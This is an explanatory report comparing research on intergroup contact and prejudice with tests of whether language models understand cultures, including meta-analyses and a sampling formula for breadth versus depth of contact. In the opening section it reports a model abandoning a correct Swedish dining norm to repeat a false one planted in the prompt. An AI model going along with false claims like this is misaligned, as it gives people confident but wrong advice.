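# Breadth of exposure and cross-cultural understanding in people and language models

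## What would show that a model understands a culture?

Cross-cultural understanding is the ability to make sense of how people in another culture behave and to deal with them accordingly. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have studied whether meeting members of another group changes what people think of that group. A related question applies to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which learn to write from very large collections of text. Developers can add text from more countries and languages, but it is harder to establish whether a model then understands the cultures concerned or only writes about them more fluently.

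Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, asked three models for advice on everyday situations in 75 countries. One question was about Sweden, where a guest may decline a second helping of food without being rude. When the prompt named only the country, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered that "it's considered polite to decline a second helping" if one does not want more. When the researchers added a false version of the norm to the prompt, the same model answered that declining is impolite in Sweden, "especially when offered by a host". The models also gave inconsistent answers when the prompt named only the country and made no false claim. In 17 to 27% of all cases, they picked the documented behaviour from two options but failed to recommend it clearly when asked for open advice.

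A cultural norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation. Llama's first answer shows cultural knowledge, meaning facts about a culture that a model can state or recognise when asked. Its second answer shows surface fluency, meaning correct language and recognisable cultural references without the ability to apply them to new cases. Cultural competence is the ability to interpret a situation and act appropriately within a culture without being told its norms, and an adviser who had it would have kept to the first answer.

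A model's surface fluency is easy to mistake for cultural competence because its replies are often polite. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) studied taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger to be his guest this time. Most outsiders would think it courteous to thank him warmly, but the driver expects the passenger to insist on paying. An automatic politeness checker approved 84% of one model's replies to such scenes, but only 42% met Persian expectations.

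The idea of competence comes from research on people. In *A model of intercultural competence and its implications*, Deardorff (2006) had 20 experts propose and rate definitions over successive rounds until they reached at least 80% agreement on the key characteristics. Deardorff's *Intercultural Competence Model* (2006) arranges the result as a pyramid. Attitudes such as curiosity and tolerance of ambiguity form the base. The next level contains skills, such as observing and interpreting, and knowledge, including awareness of one's own culture. These support an inner change towards adaptability and empathy. The top level is conduct, which means behaving and communicating "effectively and appropriately" to achieve one's goals to some degree.

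Only part of this applies to a model. Researchers can check its knowledge and conduct from its answers, but not its curiosity or empathy, because it can reproduce the wording of both from the text it learned from. This report's definition of competence therefore keeps the top of the pyramid and leaves out the attitudes. Deardorff (2019) also holds that assessment must combine several methods and perspectives, and a single score is as inadequate for a model as it is for a student.

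### Four tests

As a working definition, a model understands a culture to the degree that it can predict cases it has not seen, use its knowledge unprompted, reject false claims about the culture, and recognise variation within the group.

Predicting new cases requires generalising from earlier ones, and it is hard to make sure that the cases are new. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, trained models on questions about taboos and discarded any training question too close in meaning to a test question. Arif and colleagues kept eight countries out of their training material. Common sense can also pass for cultural knowledge. When Arif and colleagues named no country, their models still picked the documented behaviour from two options 70 to 78% of the time. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that correctly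 judged a behaviour inappropriate by applying general business ethics, without using the local norm it had been given. The informative cases are those in which the local norm differs from the answer the model would give without it.

Direct questions show whether a model can state a fact about a culture, but people seldom ask them. In China, for example, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers ask models whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, and also ask for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. Only the request for help shows whether a model uses what it knows without being asked about it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) make the same distinction in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. In their conversations, a user hints at a background, for instance by mentioning a thermometer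 from the French shop Fnac, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer in Celsius. The researchers separately ask the model where the user comes from, to check whether it picked up the hint. In most of the failures, the model had picked up the hint but didn't use it.

The Swedish example tests whether a model rejects false claims. A model that repeats whatever norm the prompt contains will look knowledgeable as long as the prompt is right, so a test has to include wrong statements as well as true ones. It also has to catch models that are suspicious of everything, which He and colleagues do by moving a taboo to a country where it does not apply. A green hat is an acceptable present for a Saudi, and a model that advises against it has learned to react to the hat without considering the recipient's culture.

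Variation within a group is the hardest of the four to score. Some of it belongs to an identifiable subgroup. The Tu, an ethnic group in China, have a taboo against eating horse, mule and donkey, and it would be wrong to attribute this to the Chinese in general. Much of the variation can't be assigned so clearly. For example, native Persian speakers gave the expected reply in only 82% of the scenes that called for taarof. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) describes culture as patterns of meaning and practice that people learn, share and contest. It points out that two scholars can prefer different readings of a text and still agree that both are well supported. By that standard, a good answer about a custom would indicate who keeps it and how firmly.

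This requirement can conflict with rejecting false claims. A user may correctly describe a habit of one village or family that contradicts the national norm. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist wrong norms could dismiss a person who reports a real custom of their own community.

Philosophers disagree about whether passing such tests would be enough to show understanding. Some hold that understanding is just having abilities of this kind. Others object that a system could have all of them and still only rearrange symbols that mean nothing to it. Failing the tests counts against understanding on either view, so they are useful even if the dispute is unresolved.

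There is also a practical objection, which is that a test that shows understanding in people may not show it in a model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person has grasped a concept because people misunderstand things in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake every time. The paper defines an interpretation *f* as marking each possible use of a concept as valid or invalid, with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on the set agrees with it everywhere. This guarantee covers only human interpretations. If models can misread a concept in ways that no person would, a model may answer the whole keystone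 correctly while its *f* differs from *f\** elsewhere, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but even when they did, they failed 40% of the tasks that required an example. Newer models have since replaced these seven, and none of the concepts was a cultural norm, but the same reasoning applies to norms. A person who can explain the Swedish custom is unlikely to advise a guest to do the opposite because of one sentence in the question. A model's correct explanation is much weaker evidence of what it will advise.

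### The contact hypothesis

Research on people began from a more urgent problem than advice to dinner guests. Müller, Ninković and colleagues, in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, trace it to the years after the Second World War, when social scientists disagreed about whether bringing hostile groups together would calm them or inflame them. The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the answer that became standard in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). According to his contact hypothesis, meetings between groups reduce prejudice when certain conditions hold. Allport's conditions are:

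- equal status of the groups within the situation;
- common goals;
- cooperation between the groups, without competition;
- support from authorities, law or custom.

Allport expected that people who met in this way would begin to see one another as individuals and teammates. He also warned that contact in bad circumstances could backfire. Thomas Pettigrew later added, in *Intergroup Contact Theory* (1998), that the situation should give people the chance to become friends. In this report, sustained engagement refers to this condition, meaning contact long enough for acquaintance or friendship. Pettigrew and Linda Tropp later concluded, in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, that Allport's conditions strengthen the effect of contact but are not essential to it.

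Nearly all of this work measures prejudice, a negative attitude towards a group and its members, rather than understanding. Someone can like their neighbours without knowing their customs, or know those customs in detail and still be hostile. A finding that contact lowered prejudice therefore does not show that anyone became better at predicting what the other group would do. Understanding may still play a part in reducing prejudice. Pettigrew proposed that contact works through four processes: learning about the other group, changed behaviour, emotional ties, and a fresh look at one's own group. The first has the most obvious counterpart in a system that learns from text.

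Contact can also be broad, consisting of short interactions with many members of another group, or deep, consisting of long interaction with one member or very few. Researchers compare programmes' effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and means that the programme moved the average score by a tenth of that spread.

### How cultural material reaches a model

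A language model does not meet people, so what it can produce about a culture comes from text, which it is trained on in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The later stages, called post-training, use example answers, preference ratings and rewards to shape how the model responds. A model could therefore absorb a norm in pretraining but learn habits in post-training that keep the norm out of its advice.

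Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs far less than pretraining, so academic experiments usually use it. He and colleagues, for instance, used 3,114 question-and-answer pairs. We can't infer from a gain produced by a few thousand purpose-written examples what a country's newspapers and novels would contribute to pretraining. Text can also enter through the prompt, from a user or a search tool, as the false Swedish norm did, and this leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged.

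Cultural coverage is how many cultures the training data represents, with how much material and from how many sources. It is the nearest thing a model has to breadth of contact. Hershcovich and colleagues contrast this breadth with "interpretive depth", meaning how well a model explains an expression in its context, supports the reading with evidence and responds to criticism. They treat it as an open question whether more breadth brings more depth.

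### Countries and languages as stand-ins

Measuring coverage requires counting cultures, but researchers mostly count countries or languages instead, largely for practical reasons. Miao and colleagues say they use countries as proxies, as is common in their field. Surveys and reference works on customs are organised by country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) could compare models with human judgements of 150 everyday scenarios because survey ratings existed for 90 societies. Some conventions, such as currency, really are national. Language is convenient because software can identify the language of a page far more easily than the culture of its writer.

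Country labels cause problems even with units of measurement. Britain mixes metric and imperial units, so Miao and colleagues had to leave it out of their questions on distance and room size. Country labels hide more variation when the subject is norms. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their country-level test does not capture differences between regions, generations and communities. People with two cultures don't fit a single label. In the taarof study, heritage speakers of Persian gave the expected reply 60% of the time, well below native speakers and well above non-Iranians.

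Language is an even looser proxy for culture. People in many countries speak Spanish, so additional Spanish text might come from Madrid, from Lima or from a translated manual. As He and colleagues write, "Language diversity does not equal cultural diversity." Their test covers 77 countries and territories in three languages, so it examines many cultures in a language foreign to them.

The choice of unit also affects what counts as success. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match a population's survey answers, and the population is usually a country. If the comparison uses national averages, a model can score perfectly by attributing the average opinion to every inhabitant, even though it misses all variation within the country.

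## Does contact between groups change what people think of each other?

Contact between groups usually improves what people think of each other, but by much less than psychologists once believed. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 515 studies, Pettigrew and Tropp found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The effect was similar for attitudes toward the people met, their whole group, and even other groups that had taken no part.

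Few of the 515 studies assigned contact at random. Most compared people who already had more contact with people who had less, and these people may have differed from the start. Someone high in right-wing authoritarianism, for example, tends both to dislike other groups and to have little contact with them. In such comparisons, contact can appear to reduce prejudice even if it has changed nobody's mind. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because they assign contact by chance.

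### From 515 studies to pre-registered experiments

*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) traces how the estimated effect of contact changed as experiments accumulated. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues reviewed 27 randomised experiments that measured outcomes after a delay. The average effect was 0.39 SD, almost the same as the earlier estimate, but it was only 0.016 SD in the three experiments whose researchers registered an analysis plan in advance. Across all 27, the more precise experiments also tended to find smaller effects.

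Both patterns suggest publication bias, the tendency for statistically significant results to be published more often than others. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. An experiment with 50 people in each group needs an estimated effect of about 0.4 SD to pass this threshold, whereas one with 1,000 in each needs only about 0.09 SD. If researchers don't publish their insignificant results, the small studies that do get published are the ones that happened to find large effects, and the published average is too high. Researchers can also try several outcomes or sets of control variables and report whichever gives a significant result. This practice, called p-hacking, can happen without any intention to deceive.

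Pre-registration makes both problems easier to detect. Researchers post their design and main outcomes in a public registry before they run the experiment, so a reviewer can look for experiments that never became papers and notice when a paper omits a registered outcome. Lowe searched three registries, narrowed 2,483 entries to 53 suitable experiments, and found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Lowe included only the outcomes that the researchers had registered as primary.

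Twenty-five of these experiments tested contact alone, for instance by comparing mixed sports teams with single-group teams. Their average effect was 0.08 SD, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, averaged 0.13 SD. Less precise experiments no longer showed larger effects, which suggests that Lowe's method removed most of the bias. Some bias may remain, since 12 suitable experiments had no results to include.

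Clochard (2026) reports higher figures in *Reducing Prejudice*, a meta-analysis of 209 outcomes from 61 papers on face-to-face contact, including papers without pre-registration. The average effect is 0.29 SD. Clochard finds signs of publication bias and p-hacking, but estimates an effect of 0.24 SD after correcting for publication bias and 0.17 SD after a deliberately conservative correction for p-hacking. The registered studies alone average 0.15 SD.

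| Review | Evidence | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few of them randomised | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomised experiments | 0.29 |
| Clochard | registered studies only | 0.15 |
| Lowe | pre-registered experiments, contact with other components | 0.13 |
| Lowe | pre-registered experiments, contact alone | 0.08 |

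Part of the remaining gap between the two reviews probably comes from how they choose outcomes. Clochard counts all the main outcomes in an article, while Lowe counts only those that the researchers named in advance. For 13 experiments covered by both Lowe's review and an earlier version of Clochard's, the average is 0.04 SD under Lowe's rules and 0.12 SD under Clochard's.

Individual programmes can do much better or worse than the average. In Lowe's statistical model, each experiment has its own true effect, drawn from a normal distribution, and the researchers' estimate differs from that effect by sampling error. For contact alone, the true effects have a mean of 0.08 SD and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The model's 95% interval for the effect of a new programme runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.35 SD, and about three in four new programmes should have a positive effect.

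### Do Allport's conditions help?

Most of the programmes met most of Allport's conditions, so a failure to meet them is unlikely to explain the small effects. Fourteen face-to-face experiments in Lowe's review met all four conditions, and their average effect was slightly below the overall figure. The average for programmes with at least four hours of contact was also slightly below it.

The Norwegian army offered one of the most favourable settings for contact to improve attitudes. Recruits of equal rank shared rooms during eight weeks of boot camp, had to cooperate on common tasks, and served under officers who enforced this. Finseraas and Kotsadam studied recruits who were randomly given a room-mate from an ethnic minority. These recruits came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, Elwert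 and colleagues randomised the seating plans of school classes, so that pupils spent several hundred hours next to an assigned classmate. Among over two thousand pupils, they detected no effect of sitting next to someone from another ethnic group on discrimination or friendships.

Whether a programme meets a condition is partly a matter of opinion. Of the 61 papers in Clochard's review, 53 claim to meet at least one. Clochard asked online participants to rate descriptions of the experiments from 0 to 100, and no paper scored above 90 for any condition. Programmes with higher scores for common goals actually had smaller effects, by about 0.07 SD for every ten points. The duration of contact made no clear difference.

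A weakness of these comparisons is that an army camp and a school class differ in much more than their goals, and any of the other differences could hide the benefit of a condition. A better test randomises the condition within a single setting, and Lowe describes three such experiments.

Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to be team-mates or opponents in a cricket league. Playing alongside men from other castes improved behaviour towards other castes. Playing against them seemed to worsen it, although that estimate was imprecise. Lowe also paid some players for their team's performance and others for their own. The benefit of being on the same team was similar under both schemes, so some competition within a team did not remove the benefit of a common goal.

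In Ghosh's experiment at a factory in West Bengal, Hindu employees worked in all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams. Mixing lowered productivity in teams whose assembly-line tasks required constant coordination, but not in teams whose tasks required little. Yet Hindus' attitudes towards Muslims tended to improve only in the mixed teams that had to coordinate constantly.

Greene and colleagues paired supporters of opposing parties in Mexico for a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards the reward, and others that only one partner's answers would count. People in both kinds of pair behaved more tolerantly immediately afterwards, but the effect lasted only among those who had worked as equals.

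These results are compatible with the disappointing averages, because a condition can make contact more effective without making its effect large. Suppose that contact between opponents worsens attitudes by 0.05 SD and contact between team-mates improves them by 0.05 SD. Common goals would then make a difference of 0.1 SD, but a programme that had them would still improve attitudes by only 0.05 SD. Comparisons across studies can also miss a benefit because few programmes lack the conditions completely. Clochard's scores for common goals range only from 43 to 86, whereas the cricket league compared team-mates with opponents. Clochard points out that opponents also have fewer pleasant encounters and less chance of becoming friends, so the cricket experiment did not vary common goals alone.

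The best predictor of a larger effect in Lowe's review was online contact, which had effects about 0.25 SD larger than face-to-face contact. Six of the seven online experiments paired supporters of rival political parties, and six used only text messages. Lowe suggests the effects may be larger because people are less anxious online, because researchers run these experiments more carefully, or because participants are more inclined to give the answers they think the researchers want. The online experiments used live conversations between two people, which are very different from reading about a group.

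### From team-mates to strangers

According to the contact hypothesis, someone who gets on with a few members of a group should also think better of the rest. Mousa tested this in Iraq, in an experiment Lowe summarises, by randomly assigning Christian amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But Mousa found no sign that the change extended to Muslims in general. The experiment detected no difference in whether players visited a restaurant in Mosul, attended a mixed social event or donated to a mixed charity.

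The cricket league had a similar result. Men who had played with other castes chose about 50% more players from other castes for a future team. They also traded and made friends with men from other castes who had not been on their team, but this effect was weaker and did not reach beyond their own village.

To check whether this is a general pattern, Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments. Effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. Only six experiments on contact alone and six on combined programmes measured both, so these figures are tentative. Clochard finds a smaller difference in the same direction, but also a clearly positive average effect on attitudes towards the whole group, so the effects of contact can generalise.

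The gap may arise because people treat a likeable team-mate as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. Or people may be reasoning well, since a few team-mates are a small sample from which to judge millions of people. Lowe proposes experiments in which researchers know exactly how informative each encounter is, so that they can calculate how far an ideal reasoner would generalise and test whether people generalise less.

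Psychologists also disagree about whether people should be aware of each other's group during contact. Brewer and Miller argued for making group boundaries less noticeable, so that people get to know one another as individuals and rely less on categories in future. Hewstone and Brown argued that people should stay aware of these boundaries, because a Christian player who never thinks of his team-mate as a Muslim has no reason to revise his opinion of Muslims. A study by Alrababa'h and colleagues supports the second view. They encouraged British football fans to think of Mohamed Salah, a Muslim player, as typical of Muslims, which helped extend the fans' goodwill towards him to Muslims in general. Meeting several members of a group may also make it harder to dismiss each of them as an exception.

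More generalisation is not always better. Someone who thinks the members of a group are all alike will conclude too much from meeting one of them. For them, the most useful effect of contact might be to show how much the group varies, so that they generalise less. A language model that attributes a national custom to everyone in a country needs the same correction.

Lowe's advice on measurement also applies to models. In Nigeria, Scacco and Warren had participants divide a sum of money between themselves and another person, who was sometimes a classmate and sometimes a stranger. Lowe suggests adding recipients from the same village, the same country and other countries to find out where the effect of contact fades. The equivalent for a model would be to test it first on norms that appear in its training material, then on other norms of the same country, and finally on norms of countries that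 the material leaves out.

### Following the same people over time

Experiments create contact that would not have happened otherwise. To study ordinary contact, researchers survey the same people repeatedly. In *Stable profiles of contact and prejudice*, O'Donnell, Friehs and colleagues analysed four such surveys from New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands, the largest with 15,384 participants. They sorted people into classes by how their contact and attitudes changed over periods of up to five years. Few people reported a substantial increase in contact. There was no class in which contact increased while attitudes turned from negative to positive. Only one of the four surveys had classes in which contact and warmth rose together, and they rose by very small amounts.

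The University of Queensland's *Everyday encounters not enough to soften prejudice* (2025) presented these results as showing that regular positive encounters "are no longer enough to reduce prejudice". The results don't support a claim that strong, because hardly anyone's contact increased and the surveys therefore provide little evidence about what happens when it does.

A re-analysis of older surveys presents a more serious challenge. Many earlier studies used a model that predicts a person's attitude in the second survey, *A₂*, from their attitude and contact in the first, *A₁* and *C₁*:

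*A₂ = aA₁ + bC₁ + error*

A positive *b* may reflect authoritarianism rather than an effect of contact, because authoritarianism can keep both a person's contact with other groups and their opinion of those groups low for years. One stricter model compares people with their own long-run averages, to test whether those who have had more contact than is usual for them later have more favourable attitudes than is usual for them.

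Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, applied the older model and two stricter ones to 31 datasets with 33,348 participants. Contact affected later attitudes in the older model but in neither of the stricter ones. People with more contact over the whole period still had better attitudes over that period, but this could be because tolerant people have more contact. The null result from the stricter models is inconclusive because only about a quarter of the data had enough statistical power to detect effects of the size usual in this field. Shulman, Meleady and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact*, also found no link between changes in contact and changes in prejudice when they surveyed people daily, weekly or monthly.

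Meleady, Shulman and colleagues, in *Contact Ruptures*, reply that contact changes too little in everyday life to test the hypothesis. The studies that preceded Allport's book examined major upheavals, such as the desegregation of public housing and merchant ships in the United States. As modern equivalents, Meleady and colleagues studied 429 students in their first year at a British university and 373 spending a year studying abroad. In both groups, contact with people of other nationalities rose abruptly and stayed higher.

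Students whose positive contact rose more also showed more favourable changes in attitude, while larger increases in negative contact went with declines. Increases in intimate contact went with better attitudes, but increases in casual contact did not. This fits Pettigrew's view that people need the opportunity to become friends. These results do not establish that contact caused the change, because nobody randomised how much each student's contact rose. Students who were already becoming more open to foreigners may have sought more contact with them.

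### Liking a group and knowing about it

Clochard's review shows that contact research rarely measures understanding. Of its 209 outcomes, 152 are survey measures of explicit attitudes, 25 are actions such as trading or choosing a room-mate, 21 come from games with money, and 11 are tests of unconscious associations. The review has no separate category for knowing another group's customs or being able to predict its members' behaviour.

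The experiments show that particular beliefs, general attitudes and interest in a culture can change separately. The Norwegian recruits revised their opinion of immigrants' work ethic without changing their overall view of immigration. In another experiment that Lowe describes, Mousa and colleagues placed Lebanese and Syrian youths in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, participants from the mixed classes had less prejudiced attitudes than those from the separate classes. However, they were also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, an effect that came mainly from the Lebanese participants. Mousa and colleagues suggest that the programme may have satisfied participants' desire for contact.

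Economists distinguish two sources of discrimination that correspond roughly to liking and knowledge. An employer may reject an applicant because they dislike the applicant's group, or because they believe its members are less productive on average. Friendship might reduce the dislike, while accurate information might correct the belief. Clochard criticises contact research for rarely establishing which of the two a programme has changed.

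The comparison between people and language models fails here, because an average effect of 0.08 SD on prejudice doesn't tell us how additional text would affect a model's knowledge of a culture. The experiments are more useful as a warning about measurement, since a large improvement on familiar cases can occur without any detectable change elsewhere.

### Is contact worth the effort?

A conversation about a group can improve attitudes towards it more than meeting one of its members. In Florida, Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers door to door. Some discussed transgender people with residents and encouraged them to take another person's perspective, while others talked about recycling. The researchers also randomised whether the canvasser was transgender. According to Lowe, the perspective-taking conversations increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and three later experiments found effects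 about half as large. Meeting a transgender canvasser had an effect of 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and no detectable effect after that. In one later experiment, contact with an immigrant canvasser had an effect of −0.05 SD.

The doorstep experiments involved only a few minutes of contact, so they can't show that a conversation would do more than a season on the same team. The Lebanese programme is a fairer comparison because it lasted 12 weeks, and there too, lessons in empathy improved attitudes and behaviour more than mixed classes did. Lowe's explanation is that people think through their attitudes in structured conversations, whereas they absorb the lessons of contact passively.

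Conversation can reduce discrimination even when nobody from the other group is present. Webb found that participants in Chennai, India, were 32% less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker for a grocery delivery. When participants first discussed such decisions with two neighbours, the discrimination disappeared. Most of what people said in these discussions favoured transgender workers, and Webb argues that this persuaded the listeners. A discussion among hostile neighbours might well have increased discrimination.

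A youth camp in West Bengal shows that the rest of a programme can matter more than the amount of contact. Ghosh and colleagues randomly assigned 412 boys to a control group or a two-week camp, where each team of ten had either two or five Muslim members and the rest were Hindu. Compared with the control group, the camp improved a combined measure of intergroup relations by 0.15 SD for Hindus and 0.1 SD for Muslims, and the effects on friendships were still there a year later. Having more team-mates from the other religion brought no further benefit overall, and it made boys 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger from that religion, an effect that came mainly from the Hindus. The researchers found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation contributed to the camp's success.

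Lowe still recommends contact as one way to reduce prejudice, because its effects are mostly positive and some forms cost very little. A school system can change its seating plans for millions of children, so even a benefit of 0.05 SD might justify the expense. The argument is plausible, but Clochard notes that none of the 61 papers calculates how much a given sum of money reduces prejudice.

The average is also low because the test was unusually strict. Lowe counted only pre-registered experiments and the outcomes their researchers had named as primary, and doubts that any other type of programme would do better by that standard. The perspective-taking conversations are promising, but it would be unfair to compare a few successful experiments with the average of a whole field.

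Contact might also have effects that most of these experiments miss. Researchers usually randomise individuals, who then return to the same social circles as the control group. If participants influence people in the control group, the difference between the two groups shrinks. Grady and colleagues instead randomised whole communities in Nigeria, where farmers and herders were in conflict. Ten communities received an 18-month programme and five did not. Mixed committees spent money on local projects such as boreholes, people discussed the conflict at public forums, and mediators worked with local leaders. Attitudes and physical security improved, although most residents had not taken part in the activities. But the programme did much more than bring people together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from contact.

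## Do many short encounters teach more than one long one?

Short encounters with many members of a group seem to give people a more accurate picture of the group, while a long encounter with one member does more for the relationship between the two people. The most direct evidence is from one experiment in India. Few earlier experiments could have shown the difference, because in half of those that Lowe reviewed, each participant met only one member of the other group, and the programmes that introduced participants to more members seldom ensured a meaningful interaction with each one.

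### The factory experiment

For *Learning About Outgroups* (2024), Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues set up a factory in India and hired Hindu and Muslim men to work there in randomly assigned pairs. Men in the deep-contact group worked with the same partner from the other religion every day, and men in the broad-contact group had a new one each day. Others worked with one partner of their own religion or belonged to a control group. The men first made bags individually for three days, so that the researchers could measure each man's productivity, and then in pairs for six days.

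To find out what the men had learned, the researchers paid them to predict how strangers would behave. According to the project's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2024), a public database of randomised trials in economics, the strangers were Hindus and Muslims who never worked at the factory and who took a survey that included several small games. In one game, they tossed a coin in private and earned money for every head they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but a group that reports far more heads than tails must contain some liars. The survey also recorded how much money people gave to someone of the other religion, whether they preferred a lottery or a sure payment, whether they used hand sanitiser, and whether they chose a romantic comedy or a horror film, as a measure of timidity. It asked how many children people wanted because one stereotype in India is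 that the other group is growing threateningly fast.

At the end of the experiment, the factory workers predicted these strangers' answers and earned money if they were right. For some questions, they also predicted their own partners' answers. This tests understanding more directly than the attitude surveys that dominate contact research, because workers can't score well by expressing goodwill and have to generalise to predict the answers of people they have never met.

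Deep contact strengthened social and economic ties with the partner. The AEA RCT Registry lists the kinds of tie the researchers planned to ask about, including loans, help finding work, shared meals and phone calls. Only broad contact reduced misperceptions about strangers from the other religion.

Neither kind of contact changed behaviour towards the wider group. The registered measures included giving money to a member of the other religion and being willing to work with a stranger from it. The researchers also planned to test civility more than six weeks after the factory work. A survey worker with a recognisably Hindu or Muslim name would send each man of the other religion a WhatsApp message asking after his family, and the researchers would record whether he replied politely.

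The men in the broad-contact group knew more about the other religion but treated its members no differently. Something other than false beliefs about honesty or hygiene may have kept the two groups apart. A Hindu man may avoid Muslim colleagues because his family would disapprove, and learning that Muslims are as honest as Hindus would not change that. More accurate beliefs can also be less favourable, because someone may discover that he had thought too well of a group.

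### The sampling argument

Chakraborty and colleagues explain their result with a model of independent sampling, in which observing several members of a group teaches more about the group than observing one member for longer. The standard formula for this kind of sample shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose that someone wants to estimate a group's average on some trait, such as generosity. Members of the group differ from one another, and the variance of their usual levels is *B*. Each member also has better and worse days, and the variance of these daily fluctuations is *W*. The person meets *n* members chosen at random, spends *m* days with each, and takes the average of everything they observe. The expected squared error of this estimate is

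*B/n + W/(nm)*

The second term depends on the total number of days, *nm*, so it stays the same however the person divides those days among partners. The first term depends only on the number of partners. If *B* and *W* are both 1 and the person has six days, as in the factory, spending all six with one partner gives an error of 1/1 + 1/6, or 1.17. Spending one day with each of six partners gives 1/6 + 1/6, or 0.33.

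More time with the same partner can never bring the error below 1, because the partner's own peculiarities remain in the estimate. One day with each of two partners brings it down to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so by this measure it teaches as much about the group's average as a lifetime with one partner.

One long encounter teaches more, however, when the aim is to know a particular partner. The error in estimating that partner's usual behaviour is *W/m*, which is 0.17 after six days together but 1.0 after one day. The table shows how the two errors change as someone divides six days among more partners.

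| Partners | Days with each | Error for the group's average | Error for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The arrangements in the middle have an advantage that neither column captures: they make it easier to recognise variation within a group. A person with only one partner can't find out how much the group's members differ from one another. Six one-day partners would show them plenty of differences, but they couldn't tell whether a man who was rude on Tuesday is usually rude or was having a bad day. To distinguish the two, they need several partners and more than one day with at least some of them.

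The benefit of breadth also depends on how much people differ. If *B* is only 0.1 and *W* is still 1, one partner gives an error of 0.27 and six partners give 0.18, so the choice makes little difference. This is the case for customs that nearly everyone in a group shares. For example, one observant Muslim can explain when the daily prayers take place about as well as six can. Tastes in films vary much more, so learning one Muslim's taste doesn't help much in predicting anyone else's.

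This may be why people learn some things about a group from one partner. In an experiment in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, Jensen randomly assigned Hindu job applicants in India a Hindu or a Muslim partner for training and placement in call-centre jobs. A year later, those with Muslim partners knew more about Islamic practices, had more positive attitudes towards Muslims, and were more likely to say that Muslims faced discrimination. Their close friends and relatives changed in the same direction, though less, even though they reported no additional contact with Muslims.

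In other experiments, contact with a single partner has changed attitudes towards the whole group. In *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp*, Majumdar (2026) paired Hindus and Muslims in India for five days of online conversation. Hindus who had chatted with a Muslim felt better about Muslims the next day, and just under three-fifths of that effect remained two weeks later. Lowe reports that Corno and colleagues found a similar effect at a South African university, where white students randomly assigned Black room-mates showed less prejudice against Black students in a test of unconscious associations.

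These experiments show that depth can produce generalised change, but they do not show that it works better than breadth, because none included a group that met several partners for the same total time. They also measured attitudes rather than knowledge, except for Jensen's questions about Islamic practices.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every day as equally informative, including the first. In practice, two people who have just met may spend their first day on small talk and instructions. If the first day with each new partner teaches nothing, six one-day partners teach nothing, while one partner for six days gives five useful days and an error of 1.2. The best choice is now three partners for two days each, with an error of 0.67. People also reveal some things, such as doubts about religion or quarrels within a family, only after they trust each other, so a long relationship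 may reveal facts that no number of short meetings would.

It also assumes that the partners are a random sample. Men who apply for factory work may be poorer, younger or more tolerant than the rest of their religious group, and meeting more of them doesn't correct for this. If the available partners differ from the group's average by 1 on the scale used above, the squared error rises by 1 no matter how many of them a person meets. Six such partners give an error of 1.33, worse than the 1.17 from one partner drawn at random from the whole group. Six men from the same street also provide less information than six men from different towns, because they resemble one another more.

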